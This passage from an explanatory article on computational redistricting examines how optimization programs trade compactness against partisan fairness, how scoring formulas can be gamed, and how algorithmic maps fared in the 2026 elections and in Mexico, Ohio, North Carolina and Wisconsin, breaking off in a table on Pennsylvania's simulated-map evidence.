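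In North Carolina, the most compact plans scored about 0.99 for symmetry, so compactness barely reduced symmetry. In Pennsylvania, they scored about 0.92. The maps that courts had condemned as extreme Republican gerrymanders in the two states scored around 0.9. A program that optimized only for compactness in Pennsylvania would therefore produce a map nearly as lopsided as one drawn to help Republicans.

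Schutzman's explanation is that Pennsylvania's Democrats are concentrated in cities in far-apart corners of the state, while several of North Carolina's Democratic cities are near the middle, where ordinary-looking districts can combine them with Republican countryside. In Pennsylvania's most symmetric plan, five districts reached into the Philadelphia area and four divided the Pittsburgh area.

In both states, plans with nearly perfect symmetry had much less compact districts than plans with slightly less symmetry. These plans are the best that a guided random search found, scored with one Senate election per state, so the true frontiers may be somewhat better. That wouldn't easily explain the contrast between the states, since the method was the same for both.

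In *Multi-Objective Optimization for Politically Fair Districting*, Swamy, King and Jacobson (2022) used integer programming to draw congressional districts for Wisconsin. They ran three searches, each pairing compactness with a different political measure: the efficiency gap, partisan asymmetry or the margin of victory. In each search, they found the most compact plan whose political score stayed below a limit, then varied the limit to trace the frontier.

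Wisconsin was too big for the solver, so the researchers merged neighboring units into larger blocks until the problem was small enough to solve. The frontier is therefore approximate, even though the core method is exact. They found compact plans that also did well on the efficiency gap, symmetry or competitiveness. Most of their symmetric plans were also roughly proportional, unlike those in Utah. Defenders of symmetry say people should use it where the vote is nearly even, as it was in Wisconsin, where Republicans had 48.4%.

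This is good news for reformers, because it means a state can often have a tidy map and still meet a political goal. Reformers still have to choose the goal. Swamy and colleagues say they picked their three measures for their popularity, and that the choice is not an endorsement.

### Leaving the lines to the computer

The psychologists Guest, Kanayet and Love (2019), in *Gerrymandering and computational redistricting*, make the most direct case for handing over the drawing. They suspect that some apparent gerrymandering happens because the task is too hard for people. Their program minimized the average distance between people in the same district. Like Weaver and Hess's program, it alternates between assigning small areas to district centers and recalculating the centers. To even out populations, it multiplies distances by a weight that is larger for more populous districts:

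weight of district *i* = *n*ᵢ^α / Σⱼ *n*ⱼ^α

where *n*ᵢ is the district's population. Suppose there are two districts, with 600 and 400 people, and a voter lives 10 km from the center of the larger and 14 km from the center of the smaller. With α = 0 the weights are equal and the voter joins the larger district. With α = 1 the weighted distances are 6 and 5.6, so the voter joins the smaller one. (The real program also smooths the weights from round to round.)

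In all 43 states with more than one district, the computer's map had shorter distances between people in the same district than the real map did, by about 20% on average. The reduction was larger in states with more districts. The curve Guest and colleagues fitted predicts about 13% for a state with two districts and about 30% for one with 18. They take this as a sign that big states overwhelm human mapmakers, but they call the idea a provocative conjecture.

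The evidence for it is weak. The computer's maps were bound to have shorter distances, because only the computer was programmed to minimize them. The people who drew the real maps also had to consider counties, minority voters and incumbents, and probably had more of these to consider in large states.

The program's choice of distance measure also has political effects. In Utah, the program put Salt Lake City and West Valley City in one urban district, years before the parties went to court over whether such a district should exist. In Arizona, it surrounded a small urban district in Tucson with a large rural one. Measuring the distance between people tends to keep cities whole, which gives Democrats a seat in Utah but wastes their votes in Florida.

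Guest and colleagues propose that people debate the criteria in public and that open-source programs then draw the lines. On their website, 367 visitors compared the real and computed maps of their own states, and 91% preferred the computed one. These were volunteers looking at pictures, with no information about who would win, so the result is better evidence of which shapes people like than of whether they would accept the political outcome. The proposal has merit because a published rule is easier to argue about than a line someone moved in secret, but it works only if the rule determines the map.

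### Why a rule may not determine the map

Most versions of the problem of finding the best map are NP-hard. This means that a fast method for solving every case would also give a fast method for every problem in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

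A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Imagine a state with two large precincts of equal population, one along its northern edge and one along its southern edge, and a row of small precincts between them that each touch both. If each large precinct has more people than all the small ones combined, two equal districts must have one large precinct each. Every small precinct can then join either district without breaking contiguity. If the small precincts have populations of 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9, the districts are equal only when 6 and 9 are in one and 3, 5 and 7 are in the other. Dividing a list of numbers into two groups with the same total is a classic hard problem, so exact redistricting must be at least as hard.

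Levin reports that Micah Altman's 1997 study found the common versions of the redistricting problem, including finding the most compact set of districts, to be NP-hard or closely related to NP-hard problems. In *Fair redistricting is hard*, Kueng, Mixon and Villar used simplified definitions of "legal" and "fair" to prove that deciding whether a state has any legal and fair plan is also NP-hard.

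These results are about worst cases. The number puzzle is easy for populations of ordinary size, and easier still if the districts only need to be nearly equal. The results also don't establish how slow the best method has to be. For that, theorists often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so it can no longer support arguments that optimal redistricting must take exponential time. The NP-hardness results still stand, and a method that beats exponential time can still be far too slow for a state with thousands of precincts.

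In practice, people use heuristics, which usually find good plans but can't guarantee the best one, and which require choices that are not in the rule. The program in Guest and colleagues' study stops at a local optimum, so its map depends on where the district centers start. They also had to set α, which they raised from zero in steps of 0.1 until the program produced districts with acceptable populations, then searched more finely just below that value. Another team with the same objective and a different procedure could get a different map. If several plans have almost the same score but would produce different winners, whoever runs the program can keep trying starting points and publish the result they like.

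A state can limit this by fixing the code and the starting point in advance. Because checking a plan's score is much easier than finding the best map, the state could also let anyone submit a plan and adopt the one with the best score. The choice of search method would then matter less, but how the score is defined would matter even more.

### Gaming the criteria

Plans can often score well in ways the score's designers didn't intend. For example, mapmakers may be required to split as few counties as possible. If the score counts split counties, Utah's four-way division of Salt Lake County adds one point, the same as putting a single village in a different district from the rest of its rural county. If the score counts extra pieces, the Salt Lake division adds three. A plan that cuts two counties in half therefore scores worse than the Salt Lake split under the first method (two points against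 one) but better under the second (two against three).

A party that wants to crack a big city would prefer an objective that counts split counties, because once the city's county is split, splitting it again doesn't raise the count. Ohio's constitution limits this tactic for state legislative districts with a rule that no county should be split more than once where that is feasible.

The efficiency gap has a similar weakness. It is calculated from votes, but the law requires districts to have equal populations, so a mapmaker can exploit differences in turnout. Swamy and colleagues describe an example in which a party with half the vote wins 60% of the districts and the gap is zero. Suppose the party wins three districts with 100 voters each and loses two with 150 voters each. It gets 300 of the 600 votes, needs 150 of them to win its three districts, and wastes the other 150. Its opponent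 also gets 300 votes, needs 150 to win its two districts, and wastes 150. Swamy and colleagues suggest constraining differences in turnout between districts. This would work, but only after people notice the loophole, and an optimizer may exploit it before they do.

Levin argues that a legislature could use such effects to gerrymander through an algorithm that looks neutral, which he calls hal-mandering. State courts that hear claims of partisan gerrymandering usually look for partisan intent in legislators' admissions and consultants' files, or infer it from an outlier analysis. A careful legislature would leave no admissions, and could pass a law with a respectable formula, run the program and say that the computer drew the map. For example, it might equalize the number of adult citizens in each district instead of total population, and justify this as better representation of voters. Levin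 cites research by Jowei Chen and Nicholas Stephanopoulos suggesting that this change would probably reduce minority representation.

He also thinks judges would be less suspicious of a computer's map, because experiments have found that people often trust advice more when they think it comes from an algorithm. Those experiments didn't test judges ruling on disputed maps, so this part of the argument is speculative.

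His claim that a programmer could game the statistical evidence is only partly right. If a legislature generates thousands of plans under neutral rules and picks one that is unusually good for its party, an expert can show that the plan is an outlier among plans that follow those rules. The danger is greater when the rule itself is biased, because an expert who has to follow the same rule will generate comparison plans with the same bias.

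However, a party that gerrymanders this way must use one formula for the whole state, so it can't draw a line around a particular incumbent's house. It also has to defend the formula in public and keep using it when voters move. Levin expects the losers, and sometimes the winners, to keep demanding changes to the formula, and he doubts that parties would ever agree on one. If he is right, the main protection is to make the formula hard to amend, which would also make an unfair one hard to remove.

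### Maps tuned to past votes meet a new election

Every partisan gerrymander is an attempt to optimize something, with or without a computer. The elections of November 2026 tested several new ones. In 2025 President Donald Trump urged Republican states to redraw their congressional maps before the next census. According to PBS's *Republicans won the redistricting battle*, Republicans thought new maps in eight states could win them up to 16 more seats, and Democrats hoped for up to six from California and Utah. Missouri did not use its new map.

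In *Why Republican redistricting flopped*, Cameron (2026) attributes the Texas and North Carolina maps to Republican legislatures, Florida's to its Republican governor and legislature, Ohio's to a bipartisan commission, and California's to a Democratic legislature with the voters' approval. He doesn't describe a program choosing the lines in any of them, so they should not be called algorithmic without evidence. Utah's map is the exception, since it began as one of Chen's simulated plans, but a court imposed it to stop a gerrymander. The election therefore tests the objective of winning as many seats as possible if people vote as they did last time, not a search method.

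Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 House seats. In *The fatal assumption behind Republicans' redistricting strategy*, Nichols (2026) blames the Republicans' losses on their assuming that the electorate would look like that of 2024. Republicans had redrawn the 34th District in Texas so that Trump's 2024 margin there rose from 4 points to 10, but the Democrat still won it by almost 16. In Tennessee, they moved Republican voters out of the 4th District, which cut Trump's margin there from 44 points to 24. The day after the election, the Democrat appeared to have won that district by 280 votes.

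A map that wins a party the most seats on past votes can lose them all if support shifts. Suppose a party won 55% of last year's vote in a state with ten districts of equal turnout. It could spread its voters evenly and win all ten districts with 55% each, or lose two with 35% and win eight with 60%. If its share then falls by six points in every district, the even spread wins nothing, while the second plan still wins eight.

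If the chance of a swing between five and ten points against the party is *q*, and larger swings never happen, the even spread wins an average of 10(1 − *q*) seats. It beats the cautious plan only if *q* is below 20%. A program that uses only one past election in effect sets *q* to zero, even though nobody chose that value. Americans call a gerrymander that backfires like this a dummymander.

Republicans would have lost many seats under the old lines too, so their losses don't by themselves show whether the 2026 maps were dummymanders. Cameron reported that Republicans lost all nine redrawn districts that forecasters had rated as toss-ups or as favoring Democrats. That list leaves out the redrawn districts where Republicans were favored, so it makes the strategy look worse than it was.

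Sean Trende, who had been the Utah Legislature's expert, tried a fairer comparison in *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?* (2026). For each state, he calculated how far each new district had moved from its 2024 presidential result, took the median, and applied that swing to the old districts. In North Carolina, the median was about 17.4 points. Republicans had drawn the new map to win 11 of the 14 seats, but Democrats were on course to win ten, the same number the old map would have given them. In Texas, Republicans gained one of the five seats they wanted and lost two others that the redrawing had barely changed. In Tennessee, their loss of the 4th District canceled out a gain in the 9th.

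His oddest result is for Utah. The court's map gave Democrats one safe seat, and Republicans fought it in court. But he estimates that three Republicans could have lost under the 2021 map it replaced, so the court's map may have saved the party seats.

Trende cautions that different districts might have attracted different candidates, that the Supreme Court's voting rights decision may have raised Black turnout in some states, and that officials were still counting votes when he wrote. Later analyses reached a similar conclusion. Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, found that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026), found that only North Carolina's new map seemed to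 have backfired, and only barely.

The Times also estimated that if every state had used party-blind methods, Democrats might have come close to two-thirds of the House, with nearly 20 more seats in Texas, Florida and Georgia alone. The size of the effect depends on which baseline people choose. The new maps differ from party-blind maps by dozens of seats but from the old maps by only a handful, because many of the old maps were gerrymanders too.

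The new maps would have mattered more in a close year. Before the redrawing, Democrats needed to do 3.1 points better than Kamala Harris had in 2024 to win a House majority, and by June 2026 they needed to do 4.9 points better, according to Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026). With a national swing between those two figures, Democrats would have won the House under the old maps but not under the new ones. Trende adds that the maps were not meant for one election, and expects them to work better for Republicans in 2028 or 2030 if the political climate improves for the party. A mapmaker who cares about the average over several elections could reasonably accept a bad result in one, but an incumbent who lost in 2026 would have wanted a different objective.

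## Maps made by formula in Mexico, Ohio, North Carolina and Wisconsin

A formula determines the map only if officials adopt the plan with the best score. Mexico's electoral authority has drawn districts with an optimization program since the 1990s, but it has often adopted a plan that scored worse than another available plan. Reformers in Ohio ran a public contest with a scoring formula, North Carolina's legislature started from maps that an expert had simulated, and a group in Wisconsin used an optimizer to draw a map for a court.

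The four cases are good evidence of what people decide before and after a program runs, but weak evidence of how formulas usually affect elections, because each place had its own laws and parties. Any comparison with a map that a state didn't use also requires assuming that people would have voted the same way under it.

### Mexico: a formula with room for bargaining

Mexico's lower house has 500 members, 300 from single-member districts and 200 from party lists. The National Electoral Institute (INE), an independent authority, draws the 300 districts. The constitution gives INE little guidance. Trelles, Altman and colleagues (2021), in *No Accountability without Transparency and Consistency*, explain that the constitution fixes the number of districts, guarantees each state at least two, and requires the use of the latest census. Another article protects the representation of Indigenous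 communities. INE's council chooses and ranks the remaining criteria. A technical committee of outside experts then picks the algorithm and writes a cost function, which gives better plans lower scores.

In 2013 the cost function had four terms: population differences, split municipalities, travel time within districts, and compactness. Population officially came first, but it got only 40% of the weight, and the other three terms shared 60%. The weights also didn't show how much each term mattered, because nobody had put the terms on a common scale. Suppose realistic plans differ by up to 0.1 on the population term and by up to 1 on the compactness term. With weights of 40% and 20%, population can change a plan's total by up to 0.04 and compactness by up to 0.2, so compactness would matter five times as much with half the weight.

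INE's council also let a district's population differ from the state average by up to 15%, a limit that neither the constitution nor the electoral law mentions. At the extremes, a vote in the smallest district counts for about a third more than a vote in the largest (1.15 / 0.85 ≈ 1.35). The American standard for congressional districts is far stricter, but no Mexican party had challenged the 15% rule in court.

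INE made different choices in 2017, although the census and the laws on redistricting were the same. Its program now minimized only population differences and lack of compactness. Travel times and Indigenous population became hard constraints, according to *Simulated Annealing and Artificial Bee Colony for the Redistricting Process in Mexico*. Officials dealt with municipal boundaries before the optimization began, for instance by setting aside municipalities with enough people for a district of their own. Keeping municipalities whole still formally ranked below equal population. But Trelles and colleagues point out that the two criteria became equally important in practice, because a program can't violate a constraint to improve its score.

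The program's map of each state is only a first proposal. Mexico's political parties get the same software and can submit counterproposals through their national and state representatives. The committee scores these with the same cost function and selects a plan. The parties then get a second chance to submit a plan that scores better, and the committee recommends a final plan to the council. If everyone follows the published rules, a party can change the map only by finding one with a better score.

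Trelles and colleagues used internal records to check whether this is what happened. In 2013 the program produced the best-scoring plan in only five of the 32 states, so the parties often improved on its work. In 2017 the revised program had the best score in 23 states, but INE adopted its plan in only nine.

One reason was a new rule, known as criterion 8, which let INE accept a worse-scoring plan if the parties supported it unanimously. But in 31% of states in 2017, and 19% in 2013, the winning plan had neither the best score nor unanimous support. In Nuevo León in 2017, INE introduced its own plan after the submission deadline and adopted it even though it had the worst score.

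Yucatán is an example of how the parties could use criterion 8. *How does redistricting matter?* (Trelles, Altman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the program's plan had a cost of 1.53 in 2017. In the second round, all nine parties backed a plan with a cost of 1.705. The technical committee still recommended the program's plan, but INE adopted the parties' plan. Most of the argument was about how to divide Mérida, the state capital, where parties wanted to make the southern district more competitive.

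Such exceptions have some merit, because a plan that nine rival parties support is unlikely to cheat any one of them. Parties also raised matters that the cost function left out, including community ties and violence by drug cartels. But outsiders couldn't judge these arguments at the time, because only the parties and the committee had the software and INE did not publish the counterproposals. Trelles and colleagues found no malfeasance, but they did find that INE presented the process to the public as mechanical, while most final maps came out of bargaining.

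The bargaining changed few seats. The parties made 463 counterproposals in 2017, and Trelles and colleagues estimated their effect by applying real votes to the competing maps. With the 2018 votes, the conservative National Action Party (PAN) won 54 of the 300 districts under the adopted maps, and would have won 53 under the best-scoring maps and 52 under the program's. The totals were close even though the maps were not all alike. In many states, the program moved roughly 20% to 40% of precincts out of the districts they had been in under the previous map.

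The parties were able to draw maps that helped them. With the votes cast in 2015, the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), which had ruled Mexico for most of the 20th century, would have won 27 more seats under its best combination of submitted maps than under its worst. So the criteria left some room for partisan advantage, but scoring and bargaining did not give much of it to any party. The more basic choice of electoral system had a larger effect. If Mexico had filled the whole chamber by nationwide proportional representation in 2015, the PRI would have won 53 fewer seats.

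Politics also affected whether INE adopted a new map. Its council rejected the 2013 maps in the final phase of the process. INE's former president, Leonardo Valdés, said in an interview that the PAN had negotiated a postponement because it expected to lose seats to the PRI. The old map therefore stayed in use for the 2015 election, in which the PAN won 55 districts, the same number it would have won with those votes under the rejected map.

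Mexico has since redrawn its districts. INE's *Acuerdo del Consejo General* (2021) set the criteria, their ranking and the operating rules for the new round, and a second *Acuerdo del Consejo General* (2022) approved the current 300 districts. The process included a consultation with Indigenous and Afro-Mexican peoples. Mexico first used the new districts in the 2024 election, according to *México sin “Gerrymandering” o “efecto salamandra”* (2023). The internal records the researchers studied end in 2017, so it is still unclear whether INE followed its scores more closely this time.

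### Ohio: a contest with no legal force

In 2011 a coalition of reform groups in Ohio invited the public to draw congressional maps and scored the entries with a published formula. Unlike Mexico's cost function, the formula included political criteria. It gave points for competitive districts and a fair balance between the parties, as well as for compactness and keeping counties and cities whole. The winner was Mike Fortner, a Republican state legislator from Illinois. Ohio's Republican legislature was free to ignore the result and enacted its own map, under which Republicans won 12 of the 16 seats in 2012.

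Micah Altman and Michael McDonald, who also worked on the Mexican studies, analyzed the contest in *Redistricting by Formula* (2018). A public contest avoids one weakness of Mexico's system, because everybody can see the formula and compete on the same terms. But it has to convert unlike quantities into points, and the conversion method can affect who wins.

A losing entry can decide which other plan wins a contest, as the toy state of 25 voters shows. Suppose a contest scores plans on two criteria, few cut edges and many close districts. On each one, the best entry gets 1 point, the worst gets 0, and the others get something in between. If the entries are the row, mixed and block plans, each gets a total of exactly 1. Now someone enters the column plan, which has no close districts and as many cut edges as the row plan. It is last or tied for last on both criteria, but it lowers the bottom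 of the scale for close districts. The totals become 1.2 for the block plan, 1.1 for the mixed plan and 1.0 for the row plan, so the block plan wins and Blue gets three seats to Red's two. Organizers can prevent this by fixing both ends of each scale before they see any entries, though they still have to decide where the ends should be.

### North Carolina: a lottery among five maps

In September 2019 a state court ruled in *Common Cause v. Lewis* that North Carolina's legislative districts were unconstitutional because of their partisan bias. The Republican majority had to draw new ones, and it started with the many plans that Jowei Chen, who had testified against the state, had simulated for the case. According to Levin, legislators ranked Chen's plans on traditional criteria, kept the top five, and used a state lottery machine to pick one as a base. They then edited it, partly to separate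 incumbents it had put in the same district.

The lottery removed discretion from only one step, the choice among the five plans. That step looks a lot like Vickrey's fair procedure, since nobody could know which plan the machine would pick. But legislators chose how to rank the plans, decided to keep five rather than 50, and changed the winning plan by hand.

The plaintiffs compared the finished state House map with two sets of Chen's simulations. The map had fewer Democratic-leaning districts than 94.6% of the plans in the first set, which followed traditional criteria, and 97.8% of those in the second, which also avoided pairing incumbents. Protecting incumbents, at least as Chen's program did it, is therefore a poor explanation for the difference.

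Luck is a better explanation. A plan picked at random from the first set would look this favorable to Republicans about one time in 20. The ranking or the edits could also have caused it, and it's impossible to tell from these figures which of the three did. The figures also came from one side of the lawsuit. The court accepted that the legislators might not have selected the best possible plan, but found it reasonable for them to rely on an automated process.

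Republicans ended up with more favorable districts than most simulated plans would have given them, even though the most visible step of the procedure, a draw by lottery machine, was random. Publishing the map and its score before and after the edits would have shown how much of the advantage came from the draw.

### Wisconsin: two rulings on what neutrality requires

Wisconsin's voters are almost evenly divided, but from 2011 its legislative maps heavily favored Republicans. In 2012 Democrats got 51.4% of the vote for the state Assembly and won 39 of its 99 seats. In *The Promise of Computational Redistricting*, Amunson, Becker and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of how the state replaced these maps. They were lawyers and consultants for one of the parties to the lawsuit over the maps, and their account favors the map they drew. Their comparisons are most reliable where the court's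 consultants confirmed them.

After the 2020 census, Governor Tony Evers, a Democrat, vetoed the Republican legislature's new map, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to resolve the deadlock. In *Johnson v. Wisconsin Elections Commission* (2021), four of the seven justices declined to consider partisan bias and promised to choose the map that equalized populations with the fewest changes to the existing districts. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the state court's first choice because of how it had used race, and the four justices from the 2021 majority then adopted the map that Evers had vetoed. The 2022 elections left Republicans with 64 of the 99 Assembly seats and 22 of the 33 state Senate seats.

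A "least change" rule is easy to program. It reassigns as few people as possible to new districts while keeping district populations equal, and it needs no data on parties. But it uses the old map as its baseline, so if that map is a gerrymander, the program will preserve as much of it as equal population allows.

Janet Protasiewicz won a seat on the court in 2023, giving it a new majority. That December, in *Clarke v. Wisconsin Elections Commission*, those four justices struck down the map because Wisconsin's constitution requires contiguous districts, and at least 50 Assembly districts and 20 Senate districts included land cut off from the rest of the district. For the replacement map, the court abandoned least change. It held that judges cannot stay neutral "by failing to consider partisan impact entirely", and quoted the warning in *Gaffney* about politically mindless line-drawing.

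The dissenters had a reasonable complaint, because the court had refused to hear the partisan gerrymandering claims and could have fixed the detached pieces with much smaller changes. When the court took the case, Justice Brian Hagedorn accused the majority of using contiguity to make the court the "supreme guardian" of partisan fairness. The complaint is a strong objection to the size of the remedy but a weaker defense of least change as a neutral rule, because keeping the old map's bias helps one party however narrow the court's reason for acting. The majority's principle is also incomplete, because a duty to consider partisan impact does not specify how to measure it.

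### What the Wright team told its program

Six groups proposed replacement maps. The only one to use an optimizer was led by Steve Wright, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. The Wright team's program, like those described earlier, redrew pairs of districts in short bursts and discarded any map that another one beat on every objective. It would only consider maps that met these constraints:

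- Nesting. Each Senate district must consist of three whole Assembly districts. When the program merged and redrew two Assembly districts from different Senate districts, it also had to regroup the six Assembly districts involved into two new sets of three. There are at most ten ways to do this.
- Population. No Assembly district could differ from the average by more than 0.935%, and no Senate district by more than 0.596%. State practice allowed 1%.
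- Wards and reservations. The program could not split a ward, the local name for a precinct. Some wards had detached pieces, so the team glued them to neighboring wards to make contiguous blocks. It also kept American Indian reservations whole wherever possible, which the law did not require.
- Frozen districts. Four Senate districts in Milwaukee County had no contiguity problem, and the team left them and their 12 Assembly districts alone. These included all of the old map's heavily minority districts.
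- Compactness floors. The least compact district had to beat the least compact one in the old map on both the Polsby-Popper and Reock scores, and the averages had to be at least as good as the old map's.
- Incumbents. The team limited which sitting legislators could end up in the same district.

The compactness floors came from the map that the court had just struck down, so even this team took part of its baseline from a gerrymander. The team also made compactness an objective, because it knew that a floor was not enough. An optimizer improves only the scores included in its objectives, so with a floor alone it would probably have reduced compactness to the old map's level while improving other scores.

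The population figures show this. Under the limits above, the largest and smallest Assembly districts could differ by at most 1.87% of the average, and the Senate districts by 1.19%. In the finished map, the differences were 1.83% and 1.19%, so the program used nearly all the inequality it was allowed. Anyone who sets a limit for an optimizer should expect a map close to that limit.

The rule on incumbents involved a more disputable choice. Republican incumbents outnumbered Democratic ones by about two to one. The team wanted each party to have closer to the same number of incumbents who could run without facing a colleague, which meant pairing more Republicans. It could instead have paired the same share of each party's incumbents, which also sounds fair and would have kept the ratio at about two to one. The team justified its choice on the grounds that the gerrymander had produced that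 ratio.

The program had four objectives: more compact districts, fewer split counties, fewer split municipalities and less partisan impact. The fourth was the hardest to define. The team built a model to forecast how each ward would vote in a legislative election, using statewide results, recent trends and incumbents' advantage among voters they already represent. It then adjusted the forecast to a tied statewide vote. An ideal map would give each party 49 or 50 Assembly seats and 16 or 17 Senate seats, with the middle district in each chamber as close to a tie as possible.

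This is partisan symmetry, the standard that worked badly in Utah. It suits Wisconsin much better because tied elections are ordinary there. In tests on past elections, using only data available beforehand, the model predicted the winner in 88 of 90 contested races in 2020 and 84 of 85 in 2022. Most of these winners were easy to predict because few districts in the old maps were close. The model also forecast vote shares accurately, which is better evidence of its accuracy.

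The program produced a set of maps on an approximate Pareto frontier. The team ran it several times with different combinations of objectives, then picked a map from the frontier and touched it up by hand to produce the final map.

### How the map compared with its rivals

The court asked two political scientists, Bernard Grofman and Jonathan Cervas, to evaluate the six proposals. Besides the Wright map, there were proposals from the Republican legislature, a group of voters from the *Johnson* case, Governor Evers, the *Clarke* plaintiffs, and five Democratic senators. The table compares the Wright map with the other five, using the team's own figures.

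| Criterion | Better than the Wright map | Worse than the Wright map |
|---|---|---|
| Equal population | *Clarke*, *Johnson*, Legislature | Governor, Democratic senators |
| Counties split | *Clarke*, *Johnson*, Governor | Legislature, Democratic senators |
| Municipalities split | *Clarke*, *Johnson* | Governor, Legislature, Democratic senators |
| Wards split | None | All five |
| Reservations split | None | All five |
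| Competitive districts | None | All five |

The Governor's map and the *Johnson* group's Assembly map were also somewhat more compact on several measures. So on three of the program's four objectives, at least two maps drawn without an optimizer did better than the Wright map. The Wright map's clearest advantages were on wards and reservations, which the program treated as constraints, and on its political features. It had 20 districts where the forecast put both parties between 47% and 53%. The Legislature's map had eight, and the other maps had between 11 and 18.

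Amunson and colleagues offer fair explanations. Keeping reservations whole forced the program to split more counties and towns, and keeping every ward whole made the districts less compact. The team also had to submit its map without seeing the rival maps. They are confident that the program could have started from any of those maps and improved it, and they suggest that courts hold several rounds in which each side tries to beat the best maps so far. Mexico's experience supports this idea, since parties there improved on the maps made by that country's program in 2013. It also suggests that a court should announce how it will score the maps and then keep to that method.

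Grofman and Cervas sorted the maps into two groups by partisan fairness. They estimated that the Wright, *Clarke*, Governor's and Democratic senators' maps would each remove more than two-thirds of the old map's Republican advantage, though all four still leaned slightly Republican. The *Johnson* map would remove less than a third of that advantage, and the Legislature's map would remove none.

The *Johnson* map is the most informative of the six about neutrality. Its sponsors said they had ignored politics entirely, and it did very well on compactness and on keeping counties and towns whole, yet most of the Republican advantage survived. The sponsors favored the Republican side, so their account of how they drew the map may be incomplete. But the result fits Chen and Rodden's finding that compact, party-blind maps can favor Republicans where Democrats live close together. The other four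 maps show that this advantage was not inevitable in Wisconsin, but removing it took mapmakers who looked at election results and set out to remove it.

### How the Governor's map became law

The numbering of the Senate districts mattered more than any other part of the Wright map. Wisconsin's senators serve four-year terms, and only the 16 even-numbered seats were up for election in 2024. The 17 senators in odd-numbered seats, 12 Republicans and five Democrats, would stay in office until January 2027. Democrats needed 17 seats for a majority, so they had to win 12 of the 16 contests, which was practically impossible under most numberings.

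The team wrote a second algorithm to assign the numbers. Its main objective was to reduce partisan impact right after the 2024 election. After that, it tried to limit how many people would wait six years between Senate votes and to let as many as possible keep their district number. Unlike drawing the map, this is a problem that a computer can solve exactly. An expert for the team, Daryl DeFord, estimated the share of the statewide vote that Democrats would need to take the Senate in 2024:

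| Map | Democratic vote needed |
|---|---|
| Wright | 50.4% |
| Governor | 59.0% |
| *Clarke* | 59.2% |
| Democratic senators | 64.7% |

No candidate in a contested partisan race for statewide office had reached 56% in the previous decade. The numbering therefore decided whether control of the Senate was at stake in 2024, although it does not affect compactness, splits or any fairness score for the map as a whole.

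A critic could object that the team arranged this. If a map is balanced overall and Democrats can win 12 of the even-numbered seats with half the vote, most of the odd-numbered seats must lean Republican. The team had in effect put the Democrats' better districts first. It answers that any other order would have extended the old gerrymander for two more years. Each side can call its preferred numbering neutral, depending on whether it judges each election separately or the resulting Senate.

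On February 13, 2024, before the court had chosen a map, the Republican-led Legislature passed Governor Evers's map with the votes of 79 of its 86 Republicans and two of its 45 Democrats. The Assembly speaker, Robin Vos, said he supported it because it was "the most Republican-leaning" of the maps from the other side. Compared with the Wright map, it was likely to improve the Republican margin in the Assembly by two to six seats, and it made a Republican Senate almost certain until 2027. Evers, who would have found it hard to veto his own proposal, signed it on February 19, and the court never announced which map it preferred.

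In November, Republicans kept the Assembly by 54 seats to 45 and the Senate by 18 to 15. Donald Trump won the state by about 29,000 votes, and the Democrat Tammy Baldwin won the U.S. Senate race by about the same margin. But in 74 of the 82 Assembly districts that both parties contested, the Republican ran ahead of the average of the party's two statewide candidates. Amunson and colleagues concede that Republicans would probably have held the Assembly under any balanced map, and that the Wright map would have made only a modest difference there.

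They credit the Wright map with forcing the Republicans to act, and the timing and the legislators' own statements make this plausible. The episode is weaker evidence for computer-drawn districts, because the Senate numbering set the Wright map apart, and they acknowledge that the numbering algorithm would work on a hand-drawn map too. Vos's explanation would also make sense if he had only been worried about the other Democratic proposals. A map that no optimizer drew gave Democrats much fairer districts than they had and gave Republicans two more years in control of the Senate.

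### The Wright team's own conclusion

Amunson and colleagues, who built an optimizer and won praise for its map, say that the map isn't neutral and that no computation could produce a single neutral map. Somebody has to write the specification, and the program adds choices that a person drawing by hand never faces, such as how many steps to take before discarding the weaker maps. This admission is more credible because it goes against their interest in promoting their method.

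Matthew Petering, an industrial engineer, also sent the court a computer-drawn map, which it declined to consider. He gave each criterion a fixed weight from the start, whereas the Wright team explored the trade-offs first and chose later. The two maps were very different, even though both were drawn by algorithms for the same court. Fixed weights are more rigid, but everyone can see them before the program runs. The Wright team's method measures how much pursuing each goal sacrifices the others, and leaves the decision to people who already know the political results.

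The team argues that courts don't need to examine any of this. It says judges should test a map by how it performs, as a driver tests a car without taking the engine apart. DeFord gave the court's consultants software that ran the same tests on every proposal, so they could check the Wright map without understanding how the program had found it. The team is right about the properties that a court has decided to measure, and this approach avoids long arguments about what mapmakers intended.

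The Wright team picked one plan from a frontier of many that all did well. A court that sees only the finished map can't know which plans the team rejected or whom they would have helped. Publishing the whole frontier would let judges and opponents check the team's choice.

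## Simulated maps as evidence of partisan gerrymandering

Courts became interested in simulated maps because they had no agreed way to tell how a state's elections would have turned out without gerrymandering. In *Vieth v. Jubelirer* (2004), four justices of the U.S. Supreme Court wanted to stop federal courts from hearing partisan gerrymandering claims. Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed that the challengers should lose but left room for later claims because new technology might make the harm to voters easier to measure. Zhang (2021), in *Bolstering Faith with Facts*, calls this an open invitation to social scientists. They responded with ensembles of simulated maps. According to Levin, lawyers started using redistricting algorithms as evidence in 2015. By August 2022, they had used ensembles in lawsuits in 11 states during that redistricting cycle alone.

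### Pennsylvania: 1,000 maps and a trillion changes

In 2012, under a map the Republican legislature had drawn the year before, Democrats won 50.8% of Pennsylvania's vote for Congress but only five of its 18 seats. In *League of Women Voters v. Pennsylvania* (2018), a challenge in state court, Jowei Chen testified about two sets of 500 simulated maps. For the first set, his program followed traditional criteria: equal population, contiguity, compactness, and no unnecessary splits of counties or municipalities. For the second, it also protected 17 sitting members of Congress, without regard to party.

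| | 2011 map | First set | Second set (protects incumbents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican-leaning districts | 13 | At most 10 | At most 10 |
| Municipal splits | 68 | 40 to 58 | 50 to 66 |
| Counties split | 28 | 11 to 16 | 15 in Chen's example map |
| Average Polsby-Popper score | 0.164 | About 0.29 to 0.35 | 0.273 in Chen's example map |

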